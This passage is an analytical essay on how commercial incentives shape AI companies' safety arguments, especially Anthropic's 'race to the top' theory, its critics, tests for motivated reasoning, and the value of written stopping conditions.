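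Companies have strong commercial reasons to find such a model convincing. Martin observed in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman had just postponed OpenAI's sale over safety concerns. AI stocks fell in the days after the leading companies called for a slowdown. Amodei published his second essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut.

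Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" shows how hard it can be to separate an argument from an interest. He holds that a careful company can move the rest of the industry towards safer practices, and that it has more influence if it is ahead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company can have some influence without leading. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that he finds those practices inadequate. So the theory supports staying in the race, but it justifies leading only if the extra influence outweighs the extra speed. Anthropic has a financial interest in concluding that it does. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission, and Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

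The critics' incentives matter too. Decker's post carries a sponsorship notice from Mechanize, which is hiring software engineers, though he promises that the sponsorship doesn't affect his views. He warns that some people who want a pause dislike AI for other reasons. Companies may then treat a warning about danger as a trick, much as an army with the upper hand would treat a request for a ceasefire. Activists who already wanted to stop AI and executives who want to continue can each choose a probability of doom that suits their aims.

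A motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and companies often know more than their critics do about how far ahead they are. But an analyst can look for signs that the decision came first:

- **Swap the names.** Would Anthropic accept the same argument for racing from OpenAI, or from a Chinese company that considered itself careful? If it wouldn't, the argument depends on a claim that Anthropic is more trustworthy, and that claim needs its own evidence.
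- **Change the facts.** If a company gave one reason for racing when it was behind and the opposite reason when it was ahead, neither reason was driving the decision.
- **Separate the estimates from the choice.** One group can estimate the lead, the rival's likely response and the error rate without seeing the formula that turns them into advice.
- **Ask for the stopping condition.** Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. To make that testable, the company would have to say which result would change its mind.

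CA23 tries to infer Anthropic's plan from its conduct. It argues that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then use up its lead doing alignment research. Amodei denies that his approach means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. While Anthropic has a lead and the most dangerous systems still seem some way off, CA23's account predicts that the company will keep nearly all of that lead, whereas Amodei's predicts that it will be willing to give up a noticeable part of it. The six-week delay is slight evidence for Amodei's account, but a delay that short is compatible with either plan.

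A written stopping condition is also less useful if its author can revise it alone, as Anthropic did when it dropped its earlier pause commitments. A company could give its on-site evaluators a dated copy and let them publish any later changes. It could still change its mind for good reasons, but others could compare the new diagnosis with the old one and see which assumption changed.
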